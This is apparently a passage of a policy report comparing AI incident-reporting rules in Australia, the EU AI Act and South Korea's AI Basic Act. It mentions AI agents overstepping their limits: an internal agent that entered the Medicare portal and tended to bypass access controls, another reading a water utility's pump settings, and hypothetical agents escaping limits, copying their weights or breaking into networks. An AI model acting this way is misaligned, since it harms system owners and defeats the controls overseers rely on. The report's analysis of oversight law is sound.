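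A week later six ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. These included a digital duty of care for online services, more privacy reform, safety at work, and limits on "surveillance pricing", where sellers use a customer's data to set that customer's price. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomes the new energy but questions whether the plan is coherent. The priorities cover different problems and need different laws. The digital duty of care, for example, already has its own bill, which deals mainly with seriously harmful online material, the protection of children, and risk assessments by online services. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on the bill in November 2026, in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

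Albanese's speech came almost two months before OpenAI's email to Services Australia, so the breach cannot explain why the government decided to legislate. It probably explains the later emphasis on frontier developers. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report published in The New Indian Express, describes the planned regulator as a response to the breach.

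### The six duties announced in November

On 10 November 2026, the day it published its rapid review of the Medicare incident, the government announced six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) give similar accounts. Companies would have to:

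- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment;
- take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models;
- permit independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with the AI Safety Institute working alongside it.

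The government has announced these duties, but Parliament has not enacted them. The headline of Mills (2026), *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, wrongly says that Australia "legislates" the six obligations, although the article itself puts the legislation in early 2027. That date matches what the government said in July, but it is uncertain. EconoTimes notes that on 10 November the government gave no date for introducing a bill and promised further consultation first.

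Australia has not yet decided most of the items on the list of what a statute must specify to make a duty enforceable.

| What a statute has to specify | What the government has announced | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of the most technologically advanced models that operate in Australia | The threshold; whether the law covers models that a company never offers in Australia |
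| What companies must do | The six duties | What counts as a serious risk or an adequate control |
| Who writes the technical detail | The Office of AI is coordinating the design of the standards | Who updates them once the act is in force |
| Who checks compliance | Independent evaluators and a regulator | Who chooses and pays the evaluators; whether anyone audits the company as well as the model |
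| Which incidents companies must report | "Incidents", rapidly, to the government | The trigger, the deadline, and the treatment of near misses |
| Who the regulator is, and its powers | A targeted regulator that works with the AI Safety Institute | Its budget, and any power to demand documents or stop a model |
| Penalties | "Significant" | Amounts, and how the regulator would calculate them |
| How the law changes and fits with other law | Companies must follow updated standards | How the duties fit with privacy and cyber security law |

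The phrase "most technologically advanced" describes a model's position relative to its rivals. A model could stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one, even though its own ability to break into computers had not changed. A fixed compute threshold avoids this problem but can miss models that become capable with less computation. The government could also let the regulator designate models one by one, which is more flexible but gives companies less warning.

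The announcement identifies who would receive incident reports and promises a consequence for failing to report. It doesn't define which incidents must be reported or how soon "rapidly" is. Australian law already has precise deadlines that the drafters could copy, such as the 12 and 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure. Incidents that a company never notices are harder to cover. The duty to maintain security controls during development might help if the drafters make it include reviewing what AI agents have done.

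A duty to permit evaluation is also weak because evaluators test a model without examining its developer. An independent auditor would check, for instance, whether the developer followed its safety framework or kept the logs it said it kept. Testing the Medicare agent might have revealed that it tended to bypass access controls, but only an examination of OpenAI's records could have shown that its security team knew about the intrusion four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It is also unclear who would do the evaluating. When the Australian Government (2025) announced the AI Safety Institute, it described the institute's tasks as technical assessments, international cooperation and published research, and did not mention inspecting companies.

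The "significant" penalties would have to be very large to matter to a company of OpenAI's size. One Australian model is the Privacy Act, under which a company responsible for a serious breach of privacy can face a penalty of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30 percent of its turnover for the period, whichever is greatest. Any criminal penalties would be separate, because the proposals in the rapid review are not part of the six duties.

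The hardest gap to close may be the law's reach over foreign companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have customers and offices in Australia, so a law for companies that "operate" there would apply to them, and the government could make market access depend on compliance. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model that nobody in Australia could buy. The duties would cover such a model only if they applied to everything the company trains, wherever it trains it. The phrase "all stages of development" could be read that way, but doesn't have to be. A developer abroad that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, and has no staff or sales in Australia, might not be operating there. Even if the act covered it, the regulator would have little in Australia from which to collect a fine.

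The duty to comply with updated standards raises a more technical problem, because under the Legislation Act 2003, Australian regulations generally cannot adopt an outside document "as in force from time to time" unless the act behind them allows it. If the government wants companies to follow the current edition of an ISO standard, for example, the bill will need an express provision. Ministers could instead write the standards as regulations. This is slower, but either house of parliament can normally disallow regulations, so the decision stays with elected members.

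### The Joint Select Committee

Both houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). OpenAI had already recorded the Medicare intrusion internally, but Australia did not yet know about it. By October the incident was central to the committee's work.

On 12 October the committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice. Xinhua reports that the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. American nuclear regulators similarly station resident inspectors at power plants. The proposal goes further than the six duties, under which companies would report on themselves. An inspector with access to OpenAI's security records in August could have told Services Australia weeks earlier, but might well have missed the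 intrusion in June, since OpenAI's own staff did.

The committee also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. That would give the government some leverage over companies that want Australian land and electricity. The condition would have made no difference to an agent that OpenAI trained elsewhere.

The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the letter, and that one senator was worried about interference in an independent inquiry.

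The committee's final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations. None is law, and the government has yet to respond. On safety, the committee largely endorsed what the government had announced two weeks earlier. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI and an AI safety regulator, which it noted Albanese had already announced. It also wanted developers to pay for the Australian work they train on, and employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools.

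Independent senator David Pocock wrote a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, relays his complaint that the major parties put the interests of foreign AI companies ahead of those of Australians. He thought the committee's recommendations omitted some issues of public concern and were too weak on others, and he called for stricter safeguards in law. He also doubted that hosting data centres and training would give Australia "leverage". Much of the dissent concerns other matters, including a 5 percent levy on data centre revenue and opposition to changing copyright law.

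Industry's first reactions were mild. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, leaders of five technology companies, including the accounting-software maker Xero, call the recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them. These companies sell or use AI products but probably would not count as frontier developers, so they had little to lose from duties aimed at OpenAI and its rivals. The government has not published an estimate of the cost to frontier developers, which makes that cost hard to debate.

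Other critics think the government's plans leave out too much. When Albanese announced the standards in July, the ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, called them a good starting point but wanted much more on misinformation, deceptive deepfakes and unsafe health apps. The November duties do not address these problems. They apply only to a handful of frontier developers, whereas the 2024 guardrails would also have covered an employer that screens job applicants with a cheap, ordinary model. An applicant wrongly rejected by such a model still has to rely on discrimination and privacy law.

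## The European Union: the AI Act, its code of practice and its technical standards

The European Union has the kind of separate, economy-wide act that Australia considered in 2024 and shelved in 2025. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Those for developers of the most capable models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most of the duties for high-risk uses of AI were also due to start in August 2026. Six days before they were due, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to December 2027 or later.

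### Duties on systems and duties on models

The Act distinguishes between an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the general-purpose model that the program may run on. It bans a few kinds of system. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has included systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

A system is high-risk if it falls under either of two annexes. Annex I covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, when AI performs a safety function in them. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, policing, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must:

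- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- check the quality of the training data and look for bias;
- write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs;
- give customers usable instructions and let a person oversee the system;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- demonstrate compliance before selling the system, and monitor it afterwards.

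The Act calls a company that uses the system a deployer and gives it fewer duties. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, and tell the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that only the EU legally required model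 developers to carry out evaluations.

A company can have both sets of duties. For example, a frontier developer that sells a recruitment tool running on its own model is the provider of both a high-risk system and a model with systemic risk.

### What counts as a serious incident

The reporting duties for systems and models use the same definition. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

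- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Larkfield's agent only read the water utility's pump settings, so it caused none of these results. Even if it had stopped the pumps for a day, that might not have counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and engineers could have switched the pumps back on.

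The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this. In September 2025 the European Commission published a draft explanation for high-risk systems, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which describes in detail how it understood the definition. The draft does not bind companies or courts, and the final guidance may differ.

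The Commission interprets "malfunction" broadly, to include misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. It also considers that a system can cause harm indirectly, for example when a doctor relies on the system's misreading of a scan and the patient suffers. The provider does not have to report harm that results from a user's unexpected error.

The Commission is stricter about the harm itself. Harm to health can count as serious if it leads to a hospital stay. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, or patient records are lost and cannot be reconstructed. For damage to property, the Commission looks mainly at whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, and says the damage should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price.

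The Commission reads the Act most narrowly on fundamental rights. The Act does not require an infringement of rights to be serious, but the Commission would count only those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity would qualify, but the rejection of a single applicant because of her surname probably would not, unless the case revealed a pattern. The Commission's reason is that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. But the filter isn't in the text of the Act, and a court could decide that the legislature left out the word "serious" on purpose.

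### Reporting under Article 73

Article 73 contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems. Suppose that a program which ranks emergency calls treats a heart attack as minor, the ambulance comes late and the patient dies. The company that sells the program learns of the death on 4 March. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a page on a website that reproduces the Act, gives the steps:

1. The company must report as soon as it suspects that its program caused the death, and no later than ten days after learning of it, so by 14 March. If the patient had survived with serious injuries, it would have had to report once a link was reasonably likely, and within fifteen days at most.
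2. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, in the country where the incident happened. If the company doesn't have all the facts yet, it may send an incomplete report and finish it later.
3. The company must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the program in a way that could obscure the cause before it has told the authority. In the draft guidance the Commission mentions overwriting training data and modifying log files.
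4. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must immediately notify the Commission.

A two-day reporting limit applies to serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure and to any "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. The Act's definition includes breaches that are only "likely to harm" them, so the two-day rule as written could cover some events before anyone is harmed. However, the Commission says in its draft guidance that a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, which requires actual harm.

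Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of AI medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires them to report deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk without postponing Article 73 itself. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A national authority might interpret these provisions differently, but a provider that failed to report this winter would have a good argument that it had no duty to do so.

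### Reports that go to the AI Office

The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), which sends some reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Article 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the office is now solely responsible for most systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these systems is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office within the same 2, 10 or 15 days.

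National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a company's own model, namely those for operating critical infrastructure, AI in Annex I products, and certain systems in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

A single authority that handles all of a frontier developer's reports is more likely to notice that incidents in different countries have the same cause. But the change may mean that the country where the harm occurred is not informed. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an American company with its representative in Ireland caused an incident in Poland, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority. The article does not expressly require the Office to tell the Polish authority, although the Act's general rules on cooperation might.

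### Reports about models, and the code of practice

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Of the four elements of a reporting duty, the period is the weak one, because the article gives no number of days. The article also relies on a definition of "serious incident" written for AI systems, although it applies to models.

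The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to send a first report within these limits:

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (the code) |
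|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

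Under the code, the time allowed for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, though the company may take longer in exceptional circumstances. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a company that learned of a serious cyberattack by its model on 1 March would report by 6 March and send an update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June.

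The five-day category is the code's most important addition, because a model can break into a computer system without injuring anyone or permanently damaging anything. Its legal basis is less secure than the table suggests. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own terms, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. That reading would make the five-day category almost redundant, so the category was probably meant to cover breaches that cause none of those harms, but the code could have made this clearer. The code also does not explain what makes a breach "serious".

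Signatories have to include data on near misses only when they report an actual serious incident, and only if the near misses form a pattern connected with it. They can leave this data out of the first report. The AI Office may therefore learn that a model had been probing other companies' networks for months only after the model has done serious damage.

The code does more about incidents that a company might never notice. Signatories agree to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so a company that relied only on its own monitoring could miss many of them.

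### Who signed, and what signing changes

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55, because signing affects only how a company shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the code, which the Commission and the member states have assessed as adequate. According to the law firm AKD's guide *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A company that has not signed must explain its own approach, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission has to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

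Signing the code does not protect a company from enforcement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". It also does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU.

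A signatory that reports a cyberattack after eight days has therefore broken its commitment to report within five, but not necessarily the law. To fine the signatory, the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act, for instance by reporting with undue delay. Missing the five-day limit would be strong evidence of this, since the company had accepted that five days was feasible. The Commission could also use the code as an indication of normal practice against a company that had not signed, but this evidence would be weaker.

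### Who sees the reports

The authorities need not publish incident reports. The Act's confidentiality rules, which the code refers to, protect trade secrets and other sensitive information in the reports. Under Article 73, national authorities pass reports to the Commission and, when an incident infringes fundamental rights, inform the bodies that protect those rights. The article does not require anyone to tell the person harmed, who may never find out that an AI system was involved.

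Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to report early, as does the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But researchers and other developers cannot learn from the reports unless the authorities release summaries. Enforcement will be somewhat more public. When the AI Office finds that a provider of an AI system under its supervision has broken the Act, it must publish the decision, with the company's name and any penalty.

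### Harmonised standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify, for example, what error rate is acceptable in a recruitment tool or how to measure it. Harmonised standards should provide such details. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards by the end of April 2025 on ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

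The organisations missed the deadline. At the end of October 2025, prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments. The committee must then address the comments, and may put the text to another vote, before the Commission can cite it.

Companies may comply without the standards, but this is more expensive for some of them. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, also cover all of the AI requirements. Otherwise, it has to hire an outside assessor, and member states were also late in setting up the system for approving assessors.

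These delays are the official reason for the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its introduction says that delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities would raise costs and jeopardise the start of the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025. The negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026 but, according to Mondaq, a legal news site, disagreed about how the AI Act should apply to products with their own safety laws. The law took effect on 27 July. Among other changes, it moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so the Commission will write AI requirements into machinery law instead.

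| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; formally, Article 73 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
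| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for Annex I high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, but the duties will start on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless the legislature agrees to another delay.

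### Fines and enforcement

The largest fines, for banned practices, are up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other infringements, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent, again whichever is higher. A frontier developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for failing to report a serious incident. For smaller companies, the limit for infringements involving AI systems is generally the lower of the two amounts.

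Penalties for not reporting vary more for high-risk systems. The Act's list of infringements subject to the 3 percent limit omits Article 73, so they depend largely on national law. The Omnibus closed this gap for systems that the AI Office supervises, where infringing any applicable provision can bring a fine up to that limit. The AI Office can also enter the EU premises of the companies responsible for these systems, copy their records, order them to keep data and demand daily payments until they cooperate.

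The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines. It set out the procedure only two weeks before that date, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

Outsiders can see only some of this activity. They cannot tell how many incident reports the AI Office has received, and the office can question a company without announcing it publicly. A fine requires an investigation and a chance for the company to respond, so even an energetic regulator would be unlikely to impose one within four months.

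Staffing may matter more than the formal powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission, when they presented it in July 2025, to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They noted that the UK AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying well above normal government salaries. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

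### Whether the Act is too heavy

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. A year later the legislators partly agreed. They wrote in the Omnibus that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected". They moved the dates and also relaxed several duties. For example, companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

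Most of this burden comes from the high-risk rules, which apply to thousands of ordinary companies. The experts who drafted the safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and those companies can afford to evaluate their models and report incidents. But the experts also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or exempts less capable models, it will impose duties meant for OpenAI and Google on much smaller firms. It can make either change without a new law, so this is more a reason to update the rules than to abandon them.

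Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that the EU can sustain such rules. He points to the repeated delays and considers enforcement against American developers politically fragile. The Omnibus supports his view on the high-risk rules, which it postponed. It supports him less on frontier models, because the legislature could have postponed the Commission's enforcement powers too but did not. The law's text can't show whether the Commission will use those powers against a large American company.

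It is also uncertain how much the Act changes what developers do outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that the Act would have little effect on safety in other countries, because companies can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documentation only for Europe. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and developers will not want to build a separate version for each market. The second argument seems stronger for evaluations and for protecting a model's weights, because a company tests and guards the same weights wherever it sells access to them, but it can more easily confine incident reports to Europe.

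### Whether the guidance comes too late

The Commission and the drafters have repeatedly missed deadlines. The code, which the Act required by 2 May 2025, appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties on model providers began. The guidance on Article 73 was due on 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It was still preparing the guidance when it proposed the Omnibus two months later.

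Defenders of the original timetable can answer that the duties have been public since 2024, and that a company does not need a European standard to keep logs or test a recruitment tool for discrimination. This is true of the basic duties, but a small manufacturer also has to prove that its system is accurate enough. Without a standard, it does not know what an assessor will accept, and it may have to redo the work once the standard appears.

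The delay gives companies more time to launch high-risk systems that will be exempt from the rules. A company that puts such a system on the market before the rules start can keep selling new copies of the same design afterwards without meeting them. The exemption ends only if the company significantly changes the design, or in August 2030 if the system is intended for public authorities. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore screen applicants for years without having to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Software companies change their products often, which may limit the problem, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid changes that would count as significant.

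### Whether reporting waits for harm

For some purposes it makes little sense to wait for harm before reporting an incident, since an attack that failed by luck can be as informative as one that succeeded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists several uses for incident reports, such as discovering new risks, checking whether safety measures work and setting insurance premiums.

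One reply is that the AI Act has ways to discover danger besides incident reports. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce risks even if nothing has gone wrong, and signatories of the code send the AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The high-risk rules, once they apply, will require testing before sale. Incident reporting is meant to catch dangers that these measures miss.

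That is a fair description of the Act's design, but developers carry out most of the assessments themselves. Near-miss reports would let the AI Office check those assessments against what happened in practice. For example, a developer might report that its agents stay within their limits while its logs show that they regularly try to get around access controls. The code's five-day rule covers the more serious of these cases, but only if the company has signed the code and accepts that a breach without further harm counts.

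The Act also leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exception applies when an agent in training gets onto the internet and enters someone's computer system by accident. Under the code, signatories should also assess risks during development, but mainly for models they intend to sell. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers could argue that the model is not on the market and that the Act therefore does not cover incidents involving it.

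## South Korea: an AI statute without an incident-reporting channel

South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but neither the Act nor its implementing decree requires them to report those incidents to anyone. The science ministry drafted a notice in 2026 that would require such reports, but does not appear to have finalised it.

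Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 46 articles, on subjects such as start-ups, data centres and training data, and only six (31 to 36) contain most of the duties for companies. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials nevertheless described the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. That is doubtful, since the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had started more than five months earlier.

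### Whom the Act covers

The Act applies to "AI business operators". *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains that these include both companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program for its own doctors is generally a "user" and has no duties under the Act.

The Act covers foreign companies whose activities abroad affect the Korean market or people in Korea. Larger ones with no address in the country must appoint a domestic representative. The decree sets the thresholds, one of which is an average of a million users a day in Korea. The Act does not apply to AI built only for defence or national security.

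IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, divides the Act's duties into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance for high-impact AI. The Act defines "high-performance" AI mainly by the computation used to train it, and "high-impact" AI by what people use it for. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both and then has two sets of duties.

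### The safety duty and its three conditions

Article 32 requires the operator of a high-performance system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety incidents. The operator must submit the results to the minister of science and ICT.

In the Act, coverage depends only on a level of training compute that the government sets by decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, and adds two conditions. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists all three, and a system must meet every one:

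- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it applies the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition is awkward because a company must assess its system's risk to find out whether the law requires a risk assessment. A developer that concludes its model is fairly harmless can decide that Article 32 does not apply.

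It is unclear how many models meet all three conditions. The official count may be zero, since the ministry reportedly knew of no such model in Korea or abroad when the law took effect. Using outside estimates of training compute, Schwab and colleagues found that no Korean developer had reached 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Some foreign models almost certainly have, if the leading ones used about 10^27. Article 32 does not cover models below the threshold, however capable they are.

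Schwab and colleagues found that Korea was the only country in their sample that had legislated its own binding duties on developers rather than taking them from EU law. They also note that the Act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.

### Duties for high-impact AI

A system is high-impact if it may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in one of ten areas, which include energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. The company has to check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it does qualify, the company must:

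- make and follow a risk management plan;
- be able to explain the system's results, as far as that is technically possible;
- have a plan to protect users;
- make sure that a person can supervise the system and intervene;
- keep documents showing what it did.

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Cooley, notes that companies must also "make efforts" to assess an AI's effect on fundamental rights before they include it in a product. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a duty to make efforts.

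### Orders, fines and the grace period

If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate, and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. BKL, another Korean law firm, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order.

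If a developer ignores Article 32, the ministry must first find the violation and order the developer to correct it. It can impose a fine only if the developer disobeys the order. OpenAI reportedly spends about as much as the maximum fine every hour on reviewing its agents' past activity. For a large company, the order and the publicity around it probably matter more than the fine.

No company can have paid such a fine yet. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, describes a grace period of at least one year, so the fines start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry has also said it will limit investigations during this period to serious cases, such as deaths or grave violations of rights.

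### How the act, the decree and the notices divide the work

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the rules as a hierarchy of act, decree, notices and guidelines. For the safety duty it works like this:

| Level | Who adopts it | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Act | National Assembly | The duties to manage risks, monitor incidents and submit results | In force |
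| Enforcement Decree | The government | The figure of 10^26 and the two further conditions | In force |
| Notice on safety duties | The ministry | How to calculate compute, what to document, when to report incidents | Draft |
| Guidelines | The ministry | Checklists, examples and forms | Published, not binding |

The decree also contains exemptions. For example, a company need not tell users that a product relies on generative AI if the product's name makes that obvious.

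This arrangement lets the government change a number without going back to the National Assembly, which is useful when training methods change every few months. But it also means a duty can be in force without rules on how to perform it, as has been the case with Article 32 since January.

### Why the Act has no reporting channel

None of the 46 article titles mentions incident reporting. Article 32 requires a company to send the ministry an account of its safety measures. Suppose a developer reports in March that it has a team watching its agents day and night, and in April an agent escapes its limits and breaks into a hospital's network. The developer must respond to the incident, but the Act does not require it to tell the ministry or the hospital. The ministry could investigate if it suspected a violation, but it would first have to hear about the incident from someone else.

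The lawmakers wrote the law mainly to support an industry and left the details of the safety duty to the ministry. They probably didn't intend to keep incidents secret. Korea also already had other reporting duties. Its network law, for instance, requires online service providers to report intrusions into their own systems within 24 hours of learning of them. Like the Australian laws, it puts the duty to report on the victim.

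### The draft notice on incident reports

The ministry's first draft of the notice, from September 2025, already contained a seven-day incident-reporting requirement, according to Baker Botts. In mid-2026 the ministry consulted on a stricter version, which BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, describes in comments dated 24 August.

The draft defines an AI-related safety incident as one in which, because of a malfunction or similar cause, a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights becomes real, or serious harm to public safety occurs. The company would have to report to the ministry three times. It would have to report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and describe its immediate response within seven days of that first report. Within fifteen days of the first report, it would also have to explain the cause, the extent of the damage, what it had done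 about any remaining danger and how it would prevent a repetition.

The first deadline is shorter than any in the EU's Act or code. But the draft would not cover most near misses, because it applies only when a risk has become real. It also has no penalty of its own. The ministry could fine a company only after ordering it to report, so a company would risk little by waiting for the order.

The ministry may also lack a legal basis for requiring incident reports. Article 32 lets it specify how companies carry out the safety duties and submit their results. A company could argue that reporting individual incidents is a new duty, and Korean law requires regulatory burdens to have a basis in statute. The ministry could reply that responding properly to a serious incident requires telling the authorities. An amendment to the Act would settle the question.

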